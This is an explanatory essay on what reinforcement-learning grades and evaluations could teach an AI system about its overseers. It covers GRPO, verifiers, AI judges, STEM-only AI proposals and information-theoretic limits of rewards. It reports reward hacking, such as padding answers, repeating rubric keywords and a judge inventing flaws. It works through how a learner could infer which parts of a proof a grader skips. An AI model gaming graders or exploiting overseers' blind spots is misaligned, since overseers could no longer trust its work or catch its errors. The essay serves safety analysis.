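# What training feedback and evaluation teach an AI system about its overseers

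## Training signals, and the case for AI that knows nothing about people

Most modern AI systems first learn to predict a large body of text or other data. Developers then set them tasks, grade their attempts, and adjust them so that attempts like the well-graded ones become more common. A system's overseers are the people who choose its tasks, grade its work, and decide whether to retrain or release it. Some AI safety researchers have proposed training powerful systems only on science, engineering and mathematics, leaving out material about people, because a system ignorant of people should be worse at deceiving them. Such a science-only learner would still need grades from people or from programs that people wrote, and those grades might teach it something about those people. Researchers disagree about how much it would learn this way, and the answer affects whether the proposal could work.

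### How a grade changes a model

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that uses grades. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI described a simple version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on the models R1-Zero and R1. One problem in the paper is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The correct answer is (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. Squaring both sides twice gives an equation whose four roots add up to 0, so a solver who forgets to discard the false solutions may wrongly answer 0.

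In training, the model writes sixteen separate answers to the same problem. Its choice of words is partly random, so the answers differ. Suppose that four end with the right expression and twelve with 0 or something else. A program reads the final answer from each, which the model has to give in a fixed format, such as inside a box, and compares it with a reference answer. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0. (R1-Zero also earned a reward for putting its reasoning between the required tags; the arithmetic below leaves that out.)

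The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then turns each score into an "advantage", which is the score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. With four right answers out of sixteen, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update adjusts the model's parameters to make every token (a word or piece of a word) in the right answers a little more likely and every token in the wrong ones a little less likely. A cap limits how far one update can move these probabilities, and a penalty keeps the model close to an earlier copy of itself.

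| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 0 or 16 | no signal | no signal |

A rare success therefore moves the model much more than a common one, and a group in which every answer gets the same score doesn't move it. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) points out that when sampled answers are too alike, the signal vanishes and learning stalls. *APR* (2026), which calls GRPO the current mainstream method, describes a variant that discards the all-right and all-wrong groups and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of mixed ones. The scale of the scores makes no difference. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, which produces the same advantages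 as 1 and 0. The model receives a comparison among its own attempts, with no explanation.

The comparisons add up over training, though. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 graded answers per step, or about 5.3 million in total, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Rewards like these are the main part of the training signal, the term used here for everything in training that depends on how someone or something judged the outputs. The signal also includes written comments and decisions about which runs or versions of a model to keep.

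### Four kinds of grader, and the people behind them

The program that compared final answers is a verifier, which checks an answer by fixed rules. No person looks at the sixteen attempts, but people wrote the problem and its reference answer and decided which expressions count as equal. For example, −1/2 + √(a − 3/4) is the reference answer in another form, and a program that compared the two symbol by symbol would reject it. DeepSeek's developers also chose the 26,000 mathematics questions, and they left out proofs because it is hard to check automatically whether a proof is correct. For programming problems, their verifier ran each solution against test cases. Another model wrote the programs that generated those tests, and the developers kept the tests that separated known correct solutions from known faulty ones.

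Training a model to write proofs can involve human raters, people who read outputs and score them. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had mathematical experts mark proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic was sound but had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if they contained a fatal flaw. Experts cannot mark millions of proofs, so the team used their marks to train an AI judge, a language model that grades outputs, usually against a written list of criteria called a rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives a general form in which the judge scores each criterion separately and the reward is a weighted sum of those scores. The DeepSeek developers wrote their own rubric and gave the judge a reward of 1 minus the gap between its mark and the experts' mark. The judge then graded the proofs written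 by the model they were training. Shao and colleagues call the judge a verifier, but it is a language model reading prose, and it can misread. In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure replaced the experts' labelling entirely, so their standards reached the training only through models that had learned to copy them.

When no rule settles what counts as good, as with helpfulness, developers often train a reward model on human judgments to predict the score people would give. For R1's helpfulness, DeepSeek used a language model's judgments instead. Its reward model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses, each compared four times by a language model instructed to prefer helpful, relevant and concise answers. Human preferences entered through the wording of those instructions and the developers' choice of which comparisons to keep.

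Any of these graders can accept an output that fails the intended task. Such an output is an accepted error. For example, a model might try a = 3 in the problem above, notice that x = 1 works, and guess a formula that fits. If the guess matches the reference answer, the model scores 1 without having solved the problem. Shao and colleagues criticize all grading by final answer for this reason. The early version of their own judge could also earn full marks without doing its task properly, by predicting the experts' score while inventing flaws that the proof did not have. They trained a second judge to check whether the reported flaws were real, and its quality rating of the first judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

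Reward hacking means raising the score by producing errors that the grader accepts instead of doing the intended task. Shan and Shao report that a model graded with a rubric can do this by padding an answer to look complete, or by repeating the rubric's keywords, such as a claim to have ensured safety, without doing what they describe. Because of this problem, DeepSeek's developers used no reward models for mathematics or code. In R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, they used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps because they had found that longer exposure could lead to hacking.

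### Why anyone would want an ignorant system

Some proposals would keep an AI system from understanding people by limiting either how it can model minds or what it is trained on. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a "behaviorist genie", an AI that understands material objects and technology but can represent human minds only through some restricted class of models. One reason it gives for the restriction is that the AI might psychologically manipulate its users. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes STEM AI, a model trained purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Developers would use transparency tools, methods for inspecting a model's internal workings, to make sure that it was not thinking about anything outside those problems. Hubinger hoped that such a system could solve hard technical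 problems but would be much less able to trick people than one with detailed models of human behaviour.

Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, had reservations about his own idea. He thought the best possible STEM AI would probably still be malign, because systems with very different goals tend to converge on subgoals that put them at odds with humans. Safety would then depend on preventing such goal-seeking from arising. Leaving out human models might help, because he thought a model that represents agents such as humans is more likely to become an agent itself. The sandbox alone would not be enough, because a system that considered only technical problems could still create another system with a wider scope.

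He thought a STEM AI could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI, through advances in protein folding or nanotechnology. But he thought it could not help with alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, because that work requires thinking about people. It was the only one of his eleven proposals that might produce technology that makes advanced AI easier to build without improving anyone's understanding of how to make it safe.

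In the comments on the blog version of *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, a newsletter summary went further than Hubinger, describing such a system as very unlikely to deceive people and probably incapable of it. Another commenter doubted that it could exist, and conjectured that valuable science needs a human perspective, so a STEM AI would either model humans or be bad at science. This seems to conflate choosing problems with solving them. Choosing which problems matter requires knowing what people want, but overseers could do that, and the AI wouldn't obviously need such knowledge to solve an equation with nested square roots.

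Hubinger also left open whether machine learning would get good enough at technical subjects to make the scheme practical. That is now somewhat less doubtful, because the system that Shao and colleagues built reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. But it began as a general language model, so its success doesn't show whether a system trained without human text could do the same.

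*Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), which Hubinger cites, makes the fuller case for ignorance. In it, Kumar and Garrabrant argue for caution about human models, which are representations inside a system, explicit or implicit, that predict human judgments or behaviour. Their main example is an AI system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. Its makers are not completely sure that it is safe, so they first test it on data from invented cities, then on more outlandish ones. The designs seem reasonable and come with metrics and arguments in their favour. The makers must then decide whether to use the system on the real city, with only human judgment to check the designs. If the system knows about transit and nothing about people, a design that looks good probably looks good because it is good. If the system also knows what people approve of, the design may look good because the system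 used that knowledge.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose that 30% of the designs a system might offer are good, and that all of the good designs pass inspection. If 10% of the bad designs also pass, by luck, then a design that passes is good with probability 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.07), or about 81%. If the system can make its bad designs look good enough that 90% of them pass, while the inspectors work exactly as before, the probability falls to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.63), or about 32%.

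Kumar and Garrabrant say the makers want an independent audit, and they describe this in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Human models raise the mutual information between a system's outputs and the process that judges them, which makes the audit less independent. This formulation is a little loose, because outputs and judgments should share some information even in the ideal case, since both should depend on how good the design is. The harm comes from the additional information they share about the inspectors' mistakes.

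Keeping an AI ignorant of people reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. When inspectors reject a flawed design, engineers debug it and try again, and a version passes if the inspectors miss its flaws. Repeated often enough, this pushes the process towards designs that fool inspection. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation and consider it weaker than the pressure inside a system that models humans, because it acts less often. Grading during training is hard to place on that scale because it comes from outside the model, as an audit does, but happens far more often. R1-Zero was graded about five million times.

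Their other main argument is that knowledge of people makes bugs more dangerous. Engineers with a correct theory of safe AI may still make mistakes in building it, so systems close to the intended design should ideally be safe too. If a system meant for a bounded task ends up pursuing some objective without limit, Kumar and Garrabrant would rather the objective be abstract, such as solving puzzles, than tied to human preferences, where a flipped sign could make the system work against everything people want. A system with a good psychological model can also infer which mistakes its overseers will make and which loopholes they will overlook, so a small fault could lead it to manipulate them. And if a system accurately encodes human values and cares about satisfying them, outsiders can extract concessions from it by threatening those values.

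Kumar and Garrabrant did not present these thought experiments as decisive. They acknowledged that it is hard to specify useful work without modelling people, and that even puzzles carry a little information about whoever designed them. Their one firm practical conclusion was that developers should do human modelling very well if it is a good idea, and not at all if it is a bad one. On that view, a system with partial knowledge of people is a poor outcome, so even a small leak of such knowledge through grading would matter.

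### Three levels of knowledge

"Knowing about people" can mean several things, and arguments about training signals often slide between them.

The least a system can learn about its overseers is what a grader accepts. When Shao and colleagues trained their AI judge, a format check gave it no reward unless its response contained the phrase "Here is my evaluation of the solution:". A model that always writes the phrase has learned a fact about that check.

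Knowledge of the people who set up the grader goes beyond knowledge of the grader itself. For example, a model could represent that its training problems never included proofs because its overseers had no easy way to check them, and that they were therefore probably not reading the reasoning behind its boxed answers either. It would then have some knowledge of a particular team's resources and blind spots.

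General knowledge about people applies even more widely. For example, a model that knows that readers who are short of time tend to trust a long and fluent argument could use that on people who had no part in its training, such as the inspectors of the transit network.

How sharp the boundaries are depends on the grader. If the grader is a human rater, a predictor of what the rater accepts is already a minimal human model. Kumar and Garrabrant's own example of a human model is a predictor of people's yes-or-no approval. If the grader is a verifier, the AI system only has to predict a program's output.

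The levels need separating because evidence that a model knows what its grader accepts is often treated as evidence that it knows about people in general. For example, a model that pads its answers after training under an AI judge that favours length may have some grasp of how readers mistake length for thoroughness. But the update rule would produce the same padding in a model with no representation of a reader, because long answers scored higher and so became more likely. One way to tell the two apart is to change the grader. Knowledge of the old grader's quirks would help little with a new grader that has different ones, but knowledge of people should still help wherever the new grader shares human weaknesses.

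The two safety arguments also depend on different levels of knowledge. If auditors rely on the same checks as the grader, an audit can lose its independence as soon as a model has learned what the grader accepts. Manipulating an overseer requires a working idea of how that person, or people generally, will react.

Developers who want an AI that learns only science can remove material about people from its training data and give it only problems on subjects such as prime numbers and proteins. They still have to grade its answers, and grading is the one contact with people that such a system cannot avoid. This leaves open what the system learns about people from being graded.

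## The view that feedback always reveals something about overseers

Some researchers think that grades always reveal something about the people who give them, even when the subject is prime numbers. Kumar and Garrabrant raised this problem, which they called implicit human models, against their own proposal. A transit network is built for passengers, so it is hard even to state the design problem without describing people. A brief would have to include, for example, how many passengers travel at each hour, and from those figures a system could work out roughly when people sleep and go to work. Abstract puzzles reveal less, but somebody still had to choose them. Kumar and Garrabrant expected puzzles to carry more information about their designers if the designers had adapted them from human problems, for example by restating the transit problem without mentioning passengers.

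They claimed only that such tasks leak a little information. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued for much more in a long reply to their post, which he summarised in the Alignment Newsletter. He argues that each bit of information about what people want halves the set of behaviours an AI system might have, so twenty bits would pick out one behaviour from about a million. People want very specific behaviour from a powerful system, so it needs a great many bits and has to interpret them correctly. Shah thinks that a system able to do this necessarily has a human model, though perhaps an implicit one. He concluded that systems without a human model wouldn't be very useful and that people would therefore build other kinds, not that such systems would be dangerous.

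For narrow tasks, having information about what overseers want doesn't seem enough to show that a model understands people. A key carries enough information to open one lock out of thousands, but it doesn't represent the locksmith. Similarly, a model that learns to put its answer in a box has absorbed a few bits of information about its overseers' wishes, but it may store them only as a rule about boxes. Shah's argument works better for a general assistant, which has to guess what its users want when they ask for things that nobody specified in advance.

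### Overseeing how a system reaches its answers

*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is the transcript of a later conversation in which the two tried to find out where they disagreed. Shah began by claiming that how much a system models people depends mostly on its task and far less on the source of its feedback. If so, a system could learn physics from human overseers without learning much about them.

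Garrabrant objected that overseers do more than mark answers right or wrong. Much of the conversation concerned iterated amplification, a training scheme in which people break hard questions into easier ones and a model learns from how they do it. The people also judge how the system reasons, and Garrabrant thought these judgments would reveal a lot about the overseers even if the task was pure physics.

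Shah came to accept a version of this. Feedback on results can be nearly independent of people, because an integral is right or wrong no matter who marks it. Feedback on the process could be equally independent if there were a clean standard of good reasoning that didn't depend on humans. Without one, overseers have to use their own sense of good reasoning, and the system will pick some of it up. Shah guessed that judging the process would increase the information about humans in a physics system tenfold, though he said he had made the number up. For sales or marketing, he guessed an increase of about 1%, because those tasks already require so much knowledge of people. Near the end of the conversation, he said he hadn't appreciated the point about process when it began.

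DeepSeek's R1-Zero was trained with a verifier that did not check its reasoning, while the judge for DeepSeekMath-V2 was trained on experts' marks and read whole proofs. Mathematicians differ over which steps a proof may leave out, so a model that earns high marks from such a judge has probably learned something about the habits of those experts, though not necessarily that they were people.

Overseers could avoid this leak by grading only results, but Garrabrant and Shah both saw a drawback. A system that gets no guidance on how to reason has to find its own way, which Garrabrant compared to running an evolution, and the result might be reasoning that people can't follow. With guidance, its reasoning should be more familiar, but overseers would then have to tell whether the system was modeling them to satisfy them or to manipulate them. Garrabrant thought they had no hope of doing that,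 though they might manage to distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about people. Shah was more optimistic about oversight and considered a plan that relied on it far more likely to work.

Donald Hobson, an audience member, doubted that even disciplined overseers could keep information about themselves out of the data. Even if people only solved equations, he said, there would still be side channels, or incidental ways for information to escape. The mistakes people make when copying a long line of algebra might be one. Garrabrant agreed in theory but thought that a system might achieve something great before the side channels caused trouble. He hoped for overseers who followed procedures so strict that well-intentioned aliens could replace them with little loss.

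Hobson also thought that mutual information was too low a standard. He preferred a measure closer to the information a system shares with people beyond physics and other background facts. This seems right, because a system that knows how objects fall shares that knowledge with its overseers without having learned anything about them. Without a correction like this, the claim that feedback always reveals something about overseers is almost trivially true.

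### Where overseers' judgment enters

The table lists seven places where human judgment enters training and evaluation, with an invented example of each.

| Overseers' decision | What a learner could pick up | What that would be knowledge of |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Every problem has a short answer, and none asks for a proof | The people who set up the grader: they had no cheap way to check proofs |
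| Pass thresholds | 9.8 and 9.81 both pass | What the grader accepts, with a hint that its authors allowed for rounding |
| Partial credit | A proof with a small gap gets half marks | What the grader accepts, and how its authors weigh rigour against completeness |
| What graders overlook | Errors late in a long proof often pass | What the grader accepts; people in general, if the learner attributes the pattern to human fatigue |
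| Disagreement between graders | Identical solutions get different marks | The people who grade: there are several, or they are inconsistent |
| Which tests recur | One kind of problem keeps coming back | The people who set the tests: what they care or worry about |
| Which model versions to keep | The habits of the chosen version survive | What the reviewers accept, though the model need not represent them |

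Most of these examples begin with a pattern in the grades. The learner gains knowledge about people from this pattern only if it looks for an explanation, and often several explanations fit. For example, a program that reads only the first 600 words of a proof misses late errors as reliably as a tired mathematician does.

Partial credit gives a learner more detail than a simple pass or fail. Suppose a model writes a complete proof of a theorem, one with a small gap and one with a fatal flaw, and they score 1, 0.5 and 0. The GRPO formula gives the proof with the gap an advantage of 0, so the update neither encourages nor discourages it. If the overseers had given that proof 0.9 instead, its advantage would be +0.59, and the model would learn to write more proofs like it. The spacing of the marks therefore conveys a judgment about how much a gap matters, and sensible mathematicians might differ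 on that.

Disagreement can reveal something about individual raters. Suppose 60% of marks for a certain shortcut are passes. Every rater may be inconsistent and pass it 60% of the time, or 60% of the raters may always pass it and the rest never do. Single marks look the same in both cases. But if one rater marks two copies of the shortcut, the two marks will match 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) if raters are inconsistent, and every time if they have fixed standards. A learner could use this difference to find out that the raters fall into two groups, but only if it can tell which marks came from the same person, which overseers could prevent by shuffling the marks.

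Kumar and Garrabrant compared the problem with recurring tests to a student preparing from past exam papers. The student's score rises but becomes a worse measure of how well the student knows the subject. Past papers also show what the examiners like to ask. Whether the same happens with an AI system depends on whether the tests affect its training. An evaluation doesn't change a model's parameters if nobody acts on the result, however often overseers repeat it. But overseers usually do act on it, by adding training problems where the model did badly or by keeping one version of the model and dropping another. Choosing between versions is an example of what Kumar and Garrabrant call outer-loop optimisation, which also operates across whole training runs.

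### Treating a reward as evidence about its designer

Several researchers have worked out how a machine could use a person's feedback to infer what that person wants. They were trying to make AI systems more helpful, not studying leaks, but their formulas also show what a capable learner could in principle infer and what it would already have to know.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, imagine an engineer called Alice who programs a robot to reach a target. She expects dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, which her reward doesn't mention. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want it to treat the reward as an observation about what Alice intended, made with certain surroundings in mind. They assume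 that she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour that she would really value in the training environment:

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × expected intended value of the resulting behaviour)

The number β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. At β = 0 she picks a reward at random, and at high values she nearly always picks the best available. The robot uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, to calculate the probability that she intended each possible reward, given the one she wrote.

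What the robot can learn from Alice's silence about lava depends on where she tested it. Suppose that she could have written only two rewards, one that penalises lava and one that ignores it. If the training environment contained no lava, both would have produced the same route. She was then equally likely to write either, whatever she thinks of lava, so the robot should remain as unsure as before. Now suppose that lava lay across the direct route, and let β be 1. If Alice minds lava, let the direct route be worth 0 to her and a detour 4. If she doesn't, let the direct route be worth 4 and the detour 3. She would write the reward that ignores lava with probability 1/(1 + e⁴), or 1.8%, if she minded lava, and e⁴/(e⁴ + e³), or 73%, if she didn't. Her silence would then be evidence, by about 41 to 1, that she doesn't mind lava.

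A robot that reasons this way learns about a particular person's blind spots as well as her wishes. In the lava-free case, it can conclude that she probably never considered lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used that knowledge for safety by having the robot avoid terrain on which it couldn't trust the reward. A system with other aims could use the same knowledge to find where nobody is checking. But the robot in their model learns about Alice with help from its programmers, who give it the training environment, the list of rewards she could have written, and a model of how she expected it to behave. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, also assumes that the list of rewards and the model of behaviour are known.

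*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies the same idea to almost anything a person does around a robot. It treats each act as a choice from a set of options, which may be unstated, and matches each option to some behaviour of the robot. The person is exponentially more likely to choose better options, and β again sets how reliable they are. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on. The robot can infer that the person preferred stopping to whatever it was about to do, so even someone who only meant to prevent an accident has revealed something more general about their preferences.

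Their formula for reward and punishment comes closest to a grade. It compares what the robot did with what the person expected:

P(reward) = exp(β × value of actual behaviour) / [exp(β × value of actual behaviour) + exp(β × value of expected behaviour)]

With β = 1, work worth 2 gets a reward 73% of the time from a grader who expected 1, but only 27% of the time from a grader who expected 3. Grades therefore depend on the grader's expectations as well as on the work, and a learner that could separate the two would know something about the grader. Jeon and colleagues also give a formula for a "meta-choice", in which the person's choice among kinds of feedback is itself evidence. On that view, a decision to compare final answers without reading the proofs could be informative before the learner receives any grades.

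Their scheme also includes a 2019 proposal by Shah and others that a robot can learn preferences from the state in which people have left the world. A robot that sees shoes lined up by the door can infer that somebody wanted them that way. It considers what people might have been doing before it arrived and works out which preferences would have led them to do it. People have also arranged a set of mathematics problems, so a learner could in principle reason about it in the same way, which makes Kumar and Garrabrant's remark about puzzles more precise. But the robot can make such inferences only if it already has some idea of what people can do and how much effort it takes.

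Even a learner that knows its grader is human can't infer the grader's wishes from grades alone. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that observation can't reveal both what an agent prefers and how rational it is without an outside assumption about one or the other. The formulas above show why, since β appears only multiplied by value and reversing the sign of both changes nothing. A grader who wants correct proofs and marks sensibly would give the same grades as one who wants incorrect proofs and consistently marks against its own wishes. People dismiss the second possibility because they know what graders are like, but a learner without that knowledge would need its makers to rule it out.

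Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, focus on what the grader believes. They describe an early experiment in which people watched video of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the viewers thought it had succeeded and gave positive feedback. Lang and Forré suggest that someone who knew about this mistake could still use the feedback by treating it as feedback on the grasp the viewers thought they saw.

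In their theory, a person cares about a set of features, each with a weight. The true value of a behaviour is the sum of the weights, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. The person grades with the same weights, but multiplies each by how strongly they believe the feature is present. For example, a grader might care about two features of a proof, a sound first page with a weight of 1 and sound later pages with a weight of 3. A proof with a good first page and a late error is worth 1, but a grader who reads only the first page and assumes the rest is fine gives it 4.

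This grader would give 3 to a proof with a bad first page, again assuming that the rest is fine. A learner that accounted for this assumption could subtract one grade from the other and recover both weights, which would show that the grader cares most about the pages it doesn't read. Suppose instead that another grader forms no view of the later pages. Its grades would be the same whether the weight on those pages was 0 or 300, so no amount of feedback would reveal the weight. Lang and Forré prove that such ambiguity disappears under a general condition. Roughly, the grader's beliefs about what it observes have to vary in enough independent ways to cover the combinations of features that can occur.

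Lang and Forré's proposal is close to the opposite of keeping a system ignorant, because it relies on knowledge of a grader's beliefs. Developers could use that knowledge to correct mistaken feedback, but a system could also use it to seek out such feedback. The proposal also depends on knowledge that a science-only learner lacks. The theory assumes that the features and beliefs are known, but Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has an explicit list of the features that people use. In practice, they suggest adapting foundation models, which are large models trained on broad collections of data, usually including a great deal of human writing.

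### Does the grader read past the first page?

An invented example shows how quickly a few grades could expose a grader's habits. A learner submits five long proofs, each with one error after the first page, and the grader accepts four of them. The learner considers two hypotheses. Under hypothesis A, the grader reads whole proofs and accepts one with a late error 5% of the time. Under hypothesis B, the grader reads only the first page and accepts such a proof 90% of the time. Under both hypotheses, the grader's decisions are independent.

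Under B, the probability of four acceptances and one rejection, in any given order, is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.066. Under A it is 0.05⁴ × 0.95, or about 0.000006. The ratio is about 11,000 to 1 in favour of B. Each acceptance multiplies the odds on B by 18, and the rejection divides them by 9.5. If the learner had initially given B odds of 1 to 999, the odds are now about 11 to 1, or a probability of 92%. A pass or fail carries at most one bit, but a few surprising results can still overturn a strong belief.

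Ordinary training doesn't carry out this calculation, so the example gives only the conclusion that an ideal reasoner could reach from the same grades.

Such a reasoner must already know that the proofs are flawed. Suppose instead that it has noticed a doubtful step in each proof and gives each step an independent 50% chance of being fine. Suppose also that both kinds of grader accept sound proofs 95% of the time. The probability of an acceptance is then 50% under A and 92.5% under B, and the likelihood ratio for the five grades falls from about 11,000 to about 1.8. The odds on B barely move, from 1:999 to about 1:570, because a careful grader who saw mostly sound proofs might well have given the same marks.

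A learner can learn much about a grader's blind spots only if it can find errors that the grader misses. Suppose a grader passes four proofs without reading the second page, where each has an error. A weak learner would take the passes as a sign that the proofs were good, but a stronger one could spot the errors and realise that nobody had read that page. This is probably the best reason to worry about small leaks of information about overseers, because feedback that reveals almost nothing to today's system could reveal much more to one that is better at mathematics, even if the overseers change nothing.

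The learner must also have B among its hypotheses. Bayes' rule multiplies prior odds, so a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the grades are. Suppose the learner had considered only A and the possibility that the grader is lax everywhere, accepting 20% of errors. The five grades would favour general laxness by about 216 to 1, and the learner would become fairly sure of something false. It might correct itself later if it noticed that the grader still caught errors on the first page.

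Even then, the learner could adopt the rule that errors after the first 600 words don't count, without thinking of a reader. If a page holds about 600 words, this rule predicts the same grades as B, so the grades would not be evidence for one over the other, and a learner that had never heard of people would have little reason to prefer the version with a person in it. The predictions would differ only if something changed that matters to a reader. For example, if someone printed the proofs in smaller type, so that the first page held 900 words, a person who reads one page would start to catch errors that a program with a 600-word limit would still miss.

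## The view that a reward carries too little to teach much about people

A model may write thousands of words and receive only a single pass or fail. The opposing view is that such a grade carries too little information to teach a system much about people. Its proponents can also argue that grades don't reveal what overseers meant to reward, and that training can fit a model to its grader without giving it any idea of what the grader is. Most of the research behind these arguments was about other things, such as how to train models cheaply, so its bearing on overseers has to be inferred.

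### How much information a grade holds

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. A pass-or-fail grade therefore holds at most one bit, and less when the result is easy to predict. If a model passes a fraction p of the time, the average is:

bits per grade = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Pass/fail grades are least informative when a model is still bad at a task and has the most to learn. At a pass rate of 10%, a pass carries 3.32 bits but happens only one time in ten, while a fail carries just 0.15 bits. The average is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15, or 0.47 bits. At a pass rate of 1%, the average falls to 0.08 bits. By contrast, a model that reads the right answer instead of receiving a grade gains more information the less it expected that answer. If it gave the right answer a 1% chance, reading it provides 6.6 bits.

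Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) applies this limit to whole training runs. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains a small add-on to a model and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. To test it, the company gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B about 10,000 problems from the MATH dataset of mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the run supplied at most 320,000 bits. The smallest add-on had 3 million parameters, more than enough to store those bits, and training it worked as well as training the whole model. The same calculation for DeepSeek's R1-Zero gives 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes, which is less than a typical phone photograph.

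Thinking Machines also gives a short proof that making the model larger doesn't raise the limit. In the simplest form of this training, each update is the product of the direction that would make the model's answer more likely and the advantage, which sets how far to move and whether to move towards the answer or away from it. The direction depends only on what the model wrote, so all of the update's information about the grader's scoring comes from the advantage. If the advantage can take B different values, that is at most log₂ B bits. The proof covers policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. A system that also learned to predict what it would observe could learn more from each attempt.

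In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared how much a model can learn from grades and from ordinary text. He estimated that a model learning to predict text can gain up to 16 bits from each token at first and about 3 bits for most of its training. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets one grade, so it gains less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. A model working on a long software task may write perhaps a million tokens before it is graded, so it gains less than one bit per million. Ord cautioned that these figures are maximums and that a model may learn much less from either source.

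Bits per token matter for the cost of training, but what a system could learn about its overseers depends more on the total number of bits, which is larger than the rate suggests. Thinking Machines estimates that ordinary text carries about 1 bit per token, and Ord estimates about 3, so R1-Zero's 5.3 million bits correspond to roughly 2 to 5 million tokens of text. That is about the length of thirteen to forty novels, which could hold a great deal about people. But R1-Zero's bits were mostly about whether its answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming passed automatic checks.

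### What a few bits can do

Reinforcement learning works very well despite these limits, and the capacity argument has to allow for that. The best explanation seems to be that the few bits a reward carries are relevant to the task. A model trained to predict text has to learn from every word, including the names of minor characters and the exact phrasing of hasty comments, while a grade concerns only whether the attempt succeeded. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) explains that features of an answer that affect its grade correlate with high scores, so their influence accumulates over many attempts, while the influence of other features cancels out.

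Their experiment shows how little a model may need to store. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 mathematical word problems, but changed only 13 numbers, which fit into 26 bytes. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. The model made four attempts at each problem and went through the set three times, so it received about 90,000 grades. Those grades carried at most 90,000 bits of information, and the 13 numbers could store at most 208. Training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions instead raised accuracy to only 83%.

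The size of the improvement is uncertain, because another table in the paper lists the untrained model's score on GSM8K as 88%, a figure taken from earlier work. A second experiment used harder training problems and tested the model on six sets of mathematics questions. The model's average score rose from 40% to 50% with 13 trainable numbers, and to 55% when training could change all 7.6 billion parameters.

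Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already contained the knowledge it needed and that training only had to change its style, perhaps by making its answers longer. Their comparison of two model families supports this. Qwen models needed updates about a tenth the size of those Llama models needed to reach the same performance, and Qwen's earlier training may have included similar problems. The study tested only mathematics, so other skills may need larger updates.

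If this is right, a few bits are enough to complete an ability the model nearly has, but not to build much from nothing. Thinking Machines points out that a model that never earns any reward gets zero bits from its grades and learns nothing. Ord adds that reinforcement learning tends to teach narrow skills in great depth. One of DeepMind's game-playing systems was superhuman at Go but couldn't have played tic-tac-toe. General knowledge about people is very broad, so this kind of training is unlikely to produce it.

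### Learning a quirk and learning psychology

A grader's quirk takes much less information to learn. Suppose a learner knows of ten checks a grader might make, such as whether the units are right and whether a proof covers every case. A grader could make any combination of these checks, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible graders, and identifying the actual one takes 10 bits. The table shows the smallest average number of grades that could supply those bits.

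| Pass rate | Most that one grade can hold | Fewest grades to identify one grader in 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 10 |
| 25% | 0.81 bits | 13 |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 22 |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 124 |
| 0% or 100% | 0 bits | No number is enough |

At a pass rate of 50%, the learner could reach the minimum by submitting ten answers, each of which would fail a different possible check. If an answer passes, the grader doesn't make that check. The other rows assume equally well-chosen answers, a learner that knows exactly what is wrong with each one, and a grader that is always consistent.

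Real searches can be much slower. Suppose the quirk is that one phrase out of 1,024 always earns a pass. A learner that tries one phrase at a time will need about 512 attempts on average, because almost every grade is a fail that rules out only one phrase. The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* reports 60 training runs on a similar problem, in which a learner had to memorize one random value out of N. The results fit the prediction that a learner told only "right" or "wrong" needs a number of attempts proportional to N, while a learner shown the value needs a small, fixed number.

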